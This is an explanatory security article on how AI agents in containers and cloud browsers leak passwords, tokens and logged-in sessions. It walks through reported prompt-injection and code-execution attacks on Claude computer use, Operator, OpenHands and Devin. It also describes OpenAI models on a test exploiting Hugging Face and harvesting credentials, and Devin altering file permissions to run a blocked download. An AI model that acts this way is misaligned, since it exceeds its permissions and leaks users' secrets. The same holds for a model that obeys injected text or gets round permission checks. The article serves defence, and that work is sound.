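# Data exfiltration from containerised AI agent environments: passwords, email and logged-in sessions reachable after code execution

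## Agents, containers and what isolation separates

Data exfiltration is the movement of data out of a computer system to someone who has no right to it. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf. They are attractive targets because they need files, email, passwords and tokens for most of their work. A token is a string that gives whoever presents it access to a service. Many developers run their agents inside a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host computer's operating-system kernel. The agent environment is the container and everything in it (files, programs, settings and accounts).

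In 2023 a typical agent environment was a code interpreter, which ran short programs on files the user had uploaded. By December 2026 it can hold a working browser with session cookies, the tokens that identify a logged-in user to a website. The container still keeps the agent's code away from the host, but it mostly does not protect what the user has put inside it.

### How an agent comes to run code

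*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes an agent as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model only produces text. Software around it identifies the model's requests to use a tool, such as a web search, a mail query or a shell command, runs the tool and returns the result. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text given to the model), selects a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal.

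The returned result creates a security problem because it enters the same context as the user's request, so data from one tool can change which tool the agent calls next. The agent makes these choices at run time, so nobody can review them in advance as they might review an ordinary program. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a planted instruction can survive in them. A similar problem arose when several programs first shared a machine, and operating systems solved it by giving each process its own memory. The agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lack this separation, because tools called one after another leave their results in one shared context.

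Running code is the most general of an agent's tools. In the basic arrangement described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent writes code, a sandbox (a confined place for running untrusted code) executes it, and the output goes back to the model. Docker containers are the most common choice of sandbox. Each episode starts a fresh container from a known image and destroys it at the end, which suits a one-off calculation because little of value stays behind. An agent that works on a project for weeks needs an environment that lasts. Anthropic's *Development containers*, the instructions for running its coding agent Claude Code in a container, explains how to attach a storage volume so that the agent's login token, settings and session history survive when the developer rebuilds the container. The developer then doesn't have to log in again after each rebuild, but a standing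 credential remains inside the container.

### Containers and micro-VMs

Linux containers use namespaces to isolate processes. The Linux man-page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global system resource that makes the processes inside it appear to have their own isolated instance of that resource. A namespace for files gives a program in the container the directories of the container's own image, plus any host folder the operator has mounted there. A namespace for processes prevents the program from listing those running on the host. A namespace for the network gives it its own interfaces and addresses, or no outside connection at all.

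Resource limits stop a runaway program from using up the memory and processing power that other programs need. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a hardened example that limits the container to two gigabytes of memory, two processors and a hundred processes. It also removes administrative powers and blocks some system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel to do things like open a file or make a connection.

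System calls from an ordinary container go straight to the kernel that also runs the host. A flaw in that kernel could let code break out to the host or to other users' environments, which is called an escape. One remedy is gVisor, a layer that intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to defeat gVisor before it can reach much of the real kernel. According to Anthropic, work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor.

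A micro-VM goes further because it is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A flaw in that kernel does not directly compromise the host, since the attacker would also have to break the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, a widely used micro-VM system, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, according to Anthropic, which makes it practical to run one per session. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services run on Firecracker, as do commercial agent platforms such as E2B. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the quality of the hypervisor and the emulated devices.

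Many agents run without such a boundary. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and university forums, and Prasakis treats the figure only as an informal signal.

### Rights inside the boundary

Isolation separates a container from the host and from other containers, but code inside the container usually runs with the agent's own rights over everything placed there. A program the agent launches normally starts under the agent's user account and inherits the agent's environment variables, which are named settings that often carry keys. The kernel checks which account a file request comes from, but it cannot check whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted the request.

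Anthropic warns in its instructions for Claude Code that, when permission prompts are switched off and the agent acts without asking, development containers "do not prevent a malicious project from exfiltrating anything accessible inside the container". That includes Claude Code's own login credentials, so a container may hold a secret even if the developer has added none. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar likewise concludes that sandboxed agents in general can still leak secrets they legitimately hold if they have internet access.

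Prasakis explains the gap by describing two boundaries around the sandbox. The host boundary protects the computer from the agent, while the internet boundary keeps data from leaving and protects other people's systems from the agent. Namespaces and separate kernels enforce the host boundary, so moving from a container to a micro-VM strengthens only that one. Enforcing the internet boundary requires restricting egress, the network traffic leaving the environment, usually with an allowlist of permitted destinations. Prasakis also assumes, for design purposes, that whatever runs inside is hostile and fully privileged, however it became so. This assumption is sensible even for an agent used to tidy spreadsheets, because there are so many ways to compromise it.

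### Ways in

Code execution happens when instructions chosen by an attacker run as a program inside the agent environment. One route to it, specific to language models, is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (National Cyber Security Centre, UK, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This injection is indirect because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system.

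David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent the older attack because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps them separate. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text, not an access key) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

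Training has made crude prompt injections less effective. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a shift towards messages that resemble the social engineering used on people. Its example is a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, that posed as routine follow-up on a company restructuring and told the assistant it had authority to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails.

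Prompt injection can make an assistant that only reads and sends mail leak the contents of the inbox without running any of the attacker's code. If the agent has a shell, prompt injection can easily lead to code execution. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

A malicious package can run code without first persuading the model to do so. Coding agents often install software libraries, and installing one can run its author's code with the user's privileges, as UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) list scripts fetched at run time and tool plugins of unknown origin among the untrusted code that agents now run on developers' machines. Prasakis mentions that a model may also invent a package name and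 then install malware published under it. Podala Narasimha points out that whoever controls a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, can change its tool descriptions or responses at any time. The model reads both, so a malicious tool server can inject instructions as well as run code.

The remaining way in is a flaw in a service that handles untrusted input, which an attacker can exploit without dealing with a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models on a cybersecurity test exploited flaws in Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran commands on its worker machines. They gathered database, cloud and code-repository credentials from the workers and obtained administrator-equivalent or host-level access in several clusters. OpenAI cites the episode in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that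 no human directed".

### Three outcomes

What happens after a break-in can take three forms, which need different defences.

An attacker who copies a key, password or session cookie out of the container can use it from another machine until it expires or someone revokes it. In the words of the UT Austin slides, "disclosure has no undo", so deleting the container or restoring its files does not invalidate the stolen secret.

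An attacker can use an agent's authority without holding its key by getting the agent to make the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. It weakens one popular defence, the credential broker, a service outside the container that adds the key to approved requests so that code inside never sees it. The broker stops an attacker from copying the key, but McKerchar observes that a compromised agent can abuse the service behind the broker without it. Narrower permissions and human approval for sensitive actions help. The same pattern can also leak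 data, since an agent with permission to read and send mail can forward private messages without exposing the mail password.

In a sandbox escape, code gets through the kernel or the hypervisor to the host or to other users' environments. Micro-VMs and gVisor address this outcome, and most people have it in mind when they ask whether a sandbox is secure. An attacker who wants only the data inside the sandbox doesn't need to escape.

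One outcome can lead to another. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials found in one place to get into the next. Host-level access also exposes whatever else is on that host.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Willison's example of a single tool that meets all three is a connection to GitHub, the code-hosting site. An agent using it could read public issue reports (which anyone can file), open the user's private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

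That theft fails if any one condition is missing. Without private data, there is nothing worth sending. If everything the agent reads comes from trusted sources, the attacker has no way to inject the instruction. Without an outward channel, the secrets stay where they are even if the agent obeys the instruction and collects them, so this defence works even when the model doesn't detect the attack. Willison lists cases from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025, and in almost all of them the vendor promptly fixed the problem, usually by closing the route by which the data left.

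An alternative is to keep all three and filter out the malicious text. Willison is unimpressed by products that advertise a 95% catch rate, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through. McKerchar cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all twelve proposed defences.

Removing one of the three conditions takes care because each can take many forms. Untrusted content includes third-party package code as well as web pages and mail, and the private data may be nothing more than the agent's own login token. The outward channel is broader still, since Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. Often the task requires one of the three. An agent reviewing a stranger's pull request has to read untrusted text, so the UT Austin slides advise running it with no readable secrets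 or with no egress.

The trifecta also covers only theft. An agent with no route to the attacker can still delete files or approve a payment. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" covers those cases by widening the third condition to include changing the state of other systems, and it allows an agent to meet at most two of the three conditions. Podala Narasimha would allow all three only with human approval. Such combinations will be common because, as McKerchar concedes, people want an agent that reads their data, understands the outside world and acts on it.

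## 2023 to 2025: the container gains a browser and the user's logins

The first widely used agent environments held little worth stealing. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's code interpreter in March 2023 as part of a set of plugins. *ChatGPT plugins* describes it as a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with some temporary disk space. A session lasted as long as the chat, up to a time limit. Users could upload files, have the model write and run code on them, and download the results. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, listed more than 330 preinstalled libraries and an upload limit of 100 MB.

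OpenAI's main worry was that code written by the model might have unintended effects in the outside world, so it cut the container off from the internet. This made the tool less useful, and users had to upload any extra libraries they needed, but OpenAI called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff". Web browsing was a separate, text-only plugin that ran in its own isolated service and could fetch pages but not submit forms. Users did not log in to any accounts from inside the code interpreter's container.

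Isolation seemed to be enough protection for this design. A malicious spreadsheet could bring hostile instructions into the container, but the only files there to steal were from the user's own work. When the session ended, the container was deleted, along with anything the attacker had planted. The container's network access was also blocked, but incompletely, and researchers later got data out of ChatGPT's container through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses.

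### Inside ChatGPT's container

In 2024, Park examined ChatGPT's code interpreter, which OpenAI had by then renamed Data Analyst, for the security company Trend Micro (*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*). ChatGPT started a Docker container running Debian Linux whenever a chat needed to run code or accept a file. A small web server inside the container exchanged files and code with OpenAI's servers, and a separate Python process ran the code. That code could read and change the user's files, which were kept in one folder. Park judged that an attacker would want the user's conversations, ChatGPT's stored memories and the uploaded documents, and that the sandbox itself was not usually the target because it contained no sensitive information.

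Park wrote a background program that watched the folder for Word and Excel files and replaced their links with ones chosen by the attacker. An attacker could start such a program through prompt injection. The user would then download the altered document and perhaps send it to colleagues, who might click on a link and give away their passwords. The attack gets around the network block because the user takes the file out of the container. Ending the session stopped the program and reset the container, but sessions could last several hours.

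In June 2024, Park also found that an Excel file containing a certain hyperlink caused an error that the container's web server and OpenAI's servers failed to handle. By December the same file produced an ordinary error message, so OpenAI had apparently fixed the flaw. Park did not demonstrate any data theft using this flaw, though attackers often start by looking for badly handled input. Park's recommendations include restricting background processes and tightening file permissions inside the sandbox.

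A different weakness affected custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure and share. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that all the GPTs one person used shared one code interpreter space. The creator of a malicious GPT could therefore steal or overwrite files from that person's conversations with other GPTs, though the container kept different users apart. The files remained available until the environment reset after a period of inactivity.

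Both researchers found ways to reach uploaded files. Neither found a password or a logged-in account, because the product did not put any there.

### Anthropic's computer use and the ZombAIs test

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Users had to provide the computer. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) describes the accompanying demonstration, which Willison tried on the day of its release. It ran on the user's machine in a Docker container with a Linux desktop and the Firefox browser. The command that started it passed the user's Anthropic API key into the container as an environment variable. Claude could also install software and compile programs in the container.

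Anthropic's computer use demonstration had both a browser and code execution from the start. The original instructions for developers, *Computer use (beta)*, list a command-line tool alongside the one for controlling the desktop. Anthropic advised developers to use a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep sensitive data such as account logins away from the model, limit internet access to an allowlist, and have a person confirm important decisions. It also warned that prompt injections could reach Claude through images as well as web pages.

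Rehberger tested this within days. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes how he set up a web page with a request for any visiting agent to download and run a program, which was presented as a support tool. Claude refused some of his early attempts but then followed a simpler request. It downloaded the program with Firefox, had to search for the file, then made it executable and ran it. The program connected to a server that Rehberger controlled and gave him a command line inside the container. The title refers to "zombie", security researchers' term for a remotely controlled computer.

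Rehberger stopped after gaining control and stole nothing. A real attacker could have looked for the API key, the files in the container and any account the user had logged in to through Firefox. The attack worked because Claude had permission to download and run programs and did so on the attacker's behalf. It required no flaw in Docker, Firefox or Linux, and no escape from the container.

Anthropic has since trained the model to resist injections and added classifiers (models that sort content into categories) that scan each screenshot for them, according to *Computer use tool*, its instructions current in September 2026. When a classifier flags a possible injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says the original precautions remain important. Its demonstration still runs the desktop, the browser and the program that drives the agent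 in a single container.

Anthropic tells developers who need the model to log in to a site to put the username and password in the prompt, and warns that this increases the risk from prompt injection. The password is then in the same context as text from the web, so a successful injection could get the model to reveal it.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI took a different approach with Operator, released in January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent with its own remote browser, which the user could watch and take over at any point. Operator had no terminal for running code. When it reached a login page, it asked the user to take control and type the password, then continued in the logged-in browser once the user handed back control. OpenAI did not record or take screenshots of what the user entered.

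OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports tests of the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. The injections succeeded against the final model in 23% of the scenarios, compared with 62% for a model without any safeguards. A second model monitored the screen and paused the task when it detected a suspected injection. It caught 99% of 77 attempts devised by testers and flagged only 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. OpenAI had raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day after a round of testing, so the monitor missed about a fifth of the attempts before that update. An attacker with a new technique would face a monitor that had not yet been updated to detect it.

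In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* (2025), Rehberger placed instructions in a public GitHub issue and asked Operator to look at it. Operator followed the instructions, opened the account settings of another website where the user was logged in, copied the user's private email address and entered it into a page that Rehberger controlled. Similar attacks obtained a home address and phone number from the travel site Booking.com. Operator usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form or changing a setting, but rarely before copying text from one page to another.

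No cookie or password left OpenAI's servers during these attacks. Rehberger reported the attacks to OpenAI. About two weeks later the demonstrations stopped working, but OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. He also noted that, because the browser ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's staff could technically reach the session cookies of every site a user logged in to.

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which added a terminal and connectors. Connectors let the agent use accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access to downloads of images and certain datasets. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, so that an injection could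 not extract them.

The terminal restriction blocked one way to send data out, but the agent could still visit most of the web through its browser. The model can move data between the terminal and the browser by reading it with one tool and typing it into the other. This works even if the two share no files and run in separate containers, where code in the terminal's container cannot open the browser's cookie store.

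OpenAI's tests suggest that the model alone was weak protection against exfiltration. ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of attacks that tried to extract data already in its context, and 67% of those that required it to fetch the data first. An earlier Operator model, based on o3, resisted 80% and 75% respectively. The tests used deliberately difficult cases and left out the product's monitors and confirmation requests, so they do not measure how often the whole product fails.

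Logins worked much as they had in Operator. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the user took over the browser to log in, and cookies persisted between sessions, "just like a regular browser". In two years OpenAI had moved from a temporary disk with a few uploaded files to a remote browser that stayed logged in to the user's accounts.

### What a login leaves behind

A web server handles each request separately, and the basic web protocol has no built-in way to link requests from the same person. Websites use sessions to do this. The user first logs in with a username and password, and often a second factor such as a code from a phone. Some sites instead accept a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password. If the login succeeds, the server creates a record of the session and a long random string to identify it, then sends the string to the browser as a cookie. The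 browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site. The server uses the string to find the record and treats the request as the user's.

The server normally checks the password and second factor only at login, and after that it checks the cookie. Helme (2026) points out in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that however strong the login is, it produces "a simple string of characters". Someone who copies the string to another computer can send it with their own requests, and the server will find the same record. Helme (2026) explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that the attacker does not have to trick the user into revealing a password or defeat a passkey, because the user has already logged in.

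A copied cookie can keep working for weeks (Balliauw, 2026, *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*). It does not always give the thief full control, since many sites ask for the password again before allowing a password change or a money transfer. A stolen password may be useless without the second factor, but it works until the user changes it and may also open other accounts where the user reused it.

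Browsers keep both kinds of secret in the browser profile, a folder that also contains the browsing history. A new container starts with an empty profile, which fills up as the user logs in to sites. A developer who stores the profile on a permanent volume preserves every session in it.

Some products now also save passwords in a browser that the agent uses. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists password management and autofill among the features of a browser that ChatGPT and the user share on the user's computer.

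### From code execution to the account

Code that runs alongside a browser can often read the browser's profile directly. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) explains that malware on a machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep authentication cookies. Criminals have done this on ordinary computers for years with programs called infostealers, and they sell what they collect. In an agent's container, the browser and the attacker's code often run under the same user account, so file permissions do not stop the code from reading the browser's files.

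Many browsers encrypt cookies and saved passwords on disk. This protects them if a laptop is stolen or a backup leaks, because whoever has the files doesn't have the key. It helps much less against code running in the user's account. The browser has to decrypt a cookie to send it, so it must be able to get the key without asking the user. It usually gets the key from the operating system, which releases it to programs running under that account, including hostile ones. Some systems make theft harder by also checking which program is requesting the key, but the decrypted cookie still has to be in the browser's memory while the browser uses it.

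An attacker can also get the data through the browser's automation interface, which testing tools and many agents use to open pages, read their contents and fill in forms. A program that can connect to this interface may be able to request the cookies in decrypted form, or read a page after the browser has loaded it with the user's login. Encrypting the cookies on disk doesn't prevent this, because the browser decrypts them. The operator can limit which programs may connect, but an agent that controls its browser this way needs at least one connection open. Anthropic's demonstration worked without one because Claude used screenshots and simulated mouse clicks.

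The remaining method is to act inside the open session. The browser attaches the cookie itself, so the attacker never sees it and only needs the browser to visit the right page. A program that can move the mouse and press keys could do this, and prompt injection can do it without any code, as Rehberger showed with Operator.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, reports the same problem in several browsers with built-in agents. These browsers automatically sent the user's cookies with the agent's requests. In one test, the researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing malicious instructions. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent followed those instructions and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. In another test, instructions planted on an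 outside page made the agent collect private data from a different website where the user was logged in. Trail of Bits compares the second leak to cross-site request forgery, an older attack that web developers spent years building defences against. In that attack, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in.

Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate browser without the user's cookies. That would stop the agent from reaching existing sessions, but the company admits that it would also remove much of what makes these products convenient. If the user then logs in to the separate browser so that the agent can do its work, the agent can reach that session too.

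### Takeover and supervision

User takeover keeps the password out of the model's context and out of screenshots, so a later prompt injection cannot make the model reveal it. The method does not protect against a hostile program already running beside the browser, which could record the user's typing or steal the cookies created by the login. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware on ordinary computers that waits for users to log in to new accounts and then takes the resulting cookies.

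OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser runs on a separate computer at OpenAI. At first the browser could not log in to websites. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that since 25 August 2026 users have been able to enter their login details in a secure form that sends them directly to the remote browser. The model cannot see the details, and OpenAI does not store them. Before the form appears, another model checks the page for signs of phishing.

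The session remains in the cloud browser afterwards so that the user does not have to log in for every task. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that the cookie gives access to the account without the password or the second factor. Even if the new form protects the password, it therefore does not stop someone who steals the cookie from using the account.

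User supervision is meant to catch harmful actions by the agent after login. On email and financial sites, Operator entered a "watch mode" that paused the task whenever the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent kept this feature. Watch mode can stop an attack if the user notices it and reacts in time, but a user who has to watch every step of a task gains little from delegating it.

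OpenAI's cloud browser relies less on the user watching constantly. A task can continue after the user has closed the computer, and ChatGPT pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. OpenAI designed the confirmations for actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as a booking or payment. In tests of the earlier products, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it and ChatGPT agent in 91%, although OpenAI considers the second figure an underestimate.

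Confirmations work better against unwanted purchases than against data theft, because a purchase has an obvious final step at which the agent can stop and ask. A leak may consist of reading one page and typing into another, which agents do constantly during ordinary work. The cloud browser also asks by default before visiting a new website. This may stop data from going to an unfamiliar address, unless the user allows every site, which OpenAI advises against.

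Anthropic has taken a similar approach on users' own computers. Its *Computer use safety* explains that Claude asks permission before using each application, and that some applications are off limits by default. Anthropic describes its safeguards as imperfect. Permission to use a browser is also broad, since a single browser may hold sessions for dozens of websites.

### Clearing sessions and short expiry

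Clearing the browser's data after a task removes cookies that later code might find. Operator let users log out of every site with one click, and OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to clear the remote browser after sensitive sessions. The cloud browser's settings let users clear data for one site or for all of them. Clearing data after each task is probably the most useful habit for anyone who gives an agent occasional access to an important account, but few people are likely to keep doing it because they have to log in again each time.

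Clearing a cookie deletes the browser's copy, but a stolen copy may still work if the website's server keeps its record of the session. To stop a thief, the user has to log out on the website itself, or use its option to end all sessions, so that the server deletes the record. OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT agent told users both to sign out of sites and to remove the cookies.

A short session expiry time limits the damage without relying on the user to remember anything. If sessions end after an hour, a stolen cookie works for an hour at most. But the website sets this limit, and the agent's operator usually has no say in it. People also want agents to work unattended, and short sessions make that hard. ChatGPT agent could repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly, but with short sessions the user might have to log in for each run. Even a very short session offers little protection while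 hostile code remains in the container, because that code can also steal the next cookie.

### Cookies bound to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials, which Google developed, makes a copied cookie much less useful. At login, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key on the device and gives the public key to the website. The website then issues a cookie that expires quickly. To renew it, the browser must sign a message with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A thief who has only the cookie can use it until it expires but cannot renew it.

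The method depends on keeping the private key from being copied along with the cookie. Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that Chrome protects the key with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on Windows computers. On Macs, Chrome uses Apple's equivalent, the Secure Enclave. Either chip can sign messages with the key but does not export it, so reading every file in the browser profile does not let an attacker renew the session.

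After trials, Google made Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) publicly available in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for users of Google Workspace, its office software. Belfiore (2026), in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, reported its gradual extension to Macs in August.

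Each website also has to support the system, and few did by September. Helme's company, Report URI, began offering it for every login on 1 September, and Helme believes this was one of the first production deployments outside Google. Balliauw describes it as a draft web standard, with only experimental support in Microsoft's ASP.NET Core, a framework for building websites. For most accounts an agent might use, a copied cookie probably still works as it did in 2023.

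Websites can also weaken the protection when they try to make it reliable. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that Chrome may be unable to renew the short-lived cookie if the website's renewal service is unreachable or the security chip is busy. Chrome then falls back on a long-lived cookie if the site has issued one. This prevents a brief fault from cutting off users' access, but if the website accepts the long-lived cookie on its own, a thief who steals it can still get into the account.

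Agent containers benefit less than personal computers. Google's 2026 announcements cover Chrome on Windows and macOS, but Anthropic's demonstration runs Firefox on Linux. A container has no security chip of its own, so its operator would have to give it access to the host's chip or move the browser into a virtual machine with a simulated one.

Even with a chip, the system ties the session to a device and cannot identify which program on that device is using the browser. Hostile code running beside the browser can open pages in the user's session while the browser renews the cookie as usual. Rehberger's attack on Operator would still have worked, because the cookie never left the browser.

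## 2025: coding agents and the keys stored around them

Coding agents brought keys issued to programs into the container, whereas browser agents had brought the sessions of logged-in users. To fix a bug, a coding agent may copy a private repository, install the project's dependencies, run tests against a database and deploy the result to a cloud service. Each step can need its own credential, and the agent needs another to call the language model. Most of these keys work without a second factor because a program cannot read a code off someone's phone.

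### Where the keys sit and what they open

A working coding agent's container usually holds several of these:

| Credential | Usual location | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | Environment variable or the agent's login file | Run the model at the owner's expense |
| Repository token | Environment variable or the settings of the version-control program | Read private code and, if the token permits it, change that code |
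| Package-registry token | Settings file in the user's home folder | Publish new versions of the owner's packages, which other people then install |
| Cloud credentials | Environment variable, credentials file or metadata service | Anything the account's permissions allow, such as copying stored files |
| Project settings file | The project's own folder | Log in to the databases and paid services whose passwords it lists |

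Developers like environment variables because almost any program can read them and the key stays out of the project's code. But Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos* warns that programs the agent launches inherit these variables. A cloud key stored this way is therefore also available to the test runner, the package installer and any script that a package runs during installation.

Several products put keys in environment variables automatically. By default, Augment Code's coding agent exports every secret in scope as a variable when its virtual machine starts. Amazon's agent Kiro encrypts stored secrets and then exposes them as variables in the sandbox, according to Kiro's *Environment Variables*. Encryption protects the stored copy, but code in the sandbox needs the decrypted value, so an attacker's code running there can read it too.

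Command-line tools save their logins in files at standard locations, and those files remain after the tools exit. Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents* describes malware from the Shai-Hulud attacks, which spread through software packages. The malware searches more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including the usual locations of credentials for AWS (Amazon's cloud service), the package registry npm and remote logins to other machines. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a theft in which the malware looked for a coding agent that the developer had already installed and signed in to, switched off its approval prompts and had it search for secrets.

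A key also stays in the memory of any program using it, even if the operator has deleted the file or variable it came from. Code with administrator rights can normally read that memory, and code running under the same user account sometimes can too, depending on the kernel's settings.

An attacker can reach these keys through a flaw in the software around the model. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company BeyondTrust found in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex did not properly check the names of branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, so commands placed in a branch name could run. Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the researchers took GitHub tokens from the agent's container. An attacker with such a token could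 read a company's internal code or take over its repositories.

The model provider's key is hard to remove because the agent cannot work without it. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a test by Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who put a malicious instruction in the title of a pull request. Anthropic's automated code reviewer posted its own API key as a comment, and the same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. GitHub withholds secrets by default when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of a project, but most agent integrations use a setting that supplies them.

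NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed several agents over six months. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures, including secrets in plain text and missing egress controls.

### Rehberger's tests of OpenHands and Devin

In spring 2025 Rehberger tested two agents that work on programming tasks with little supervision. OpenHands, an open-source agent from All Hands AI, runs each conversation in a Docker container. Devin, which Cognition sells as an AI software engineer, works on a remote machine that Cognition provides. Rehberger published the results that August in a series of posts on many agents, which Willison summarised in *The Summer of Johann*.

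Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes an attack in which instructions on a web page directed the OpenHands agent to find the GitHub token in its environment and send it out. The model refused the first versions, but followed the request after Rehberger made it less direct. OpenHands also masked the token when it appeared in output, but the mask did not recognise the token in another form.

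OpenHands leaked the token through the chat window by displaying an image whose web address pointed to Rehberger's server and included the token. The server received the token as soon as the chat requested the image, without the user clicking on anything. The request came from the user's own computer, so a firewall around the container would not have blocked it. Rehberger recommended loading images only from trusted sites.

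Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reused the web page from an earlier test of Anthropic's computer use, changing only the program it offered. OpenHands downloaded and ran the program, which gave the tester remote control. The post advised users to keep running the agent in its sandbox, since this limits an attacker to what is inside, but warned that the code, data and secrets there remain exposed.

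In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger asked Devin to investigate a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool. Devin followed the link to Rehberger's website, downloaded the tool and tried to run it. When the system refused permission, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again, which gave Rehberger a command line on Devin's machine. Devin sometimes stopped the program soon afterwards, but Rehberger had set his server to send commands as soon as the program connected, and a few milliseconds were enough to take secrets.

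Cognition let users store secrets, which its coding agent Devin received as environment variables. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* shows that these secrets could leak through the terminal, the browser and images in the chat. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. In one test, a malicious GitHub issue led it to paste tokens for two services unconnected with the code, the workplace chat service Slack and the project tracker Jira, into a form on an outside website. Another attempt relied on Slack's automatic link previews, which can send data out without a click. It failed, apparently because Cognition had switched off previews for Devin's messages.

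Devin also had a tool that gave an unfinished website a public address so a user could see it. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes how injected instructions made Devin start a web server that listed its own files and then use the tool to publish it. Devin refused at first but accepted a later version of the instructions. The attacker collected the data by connecting to the public address, so a rule covering only connections that the container opens might have missed it.

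### How the makers responded

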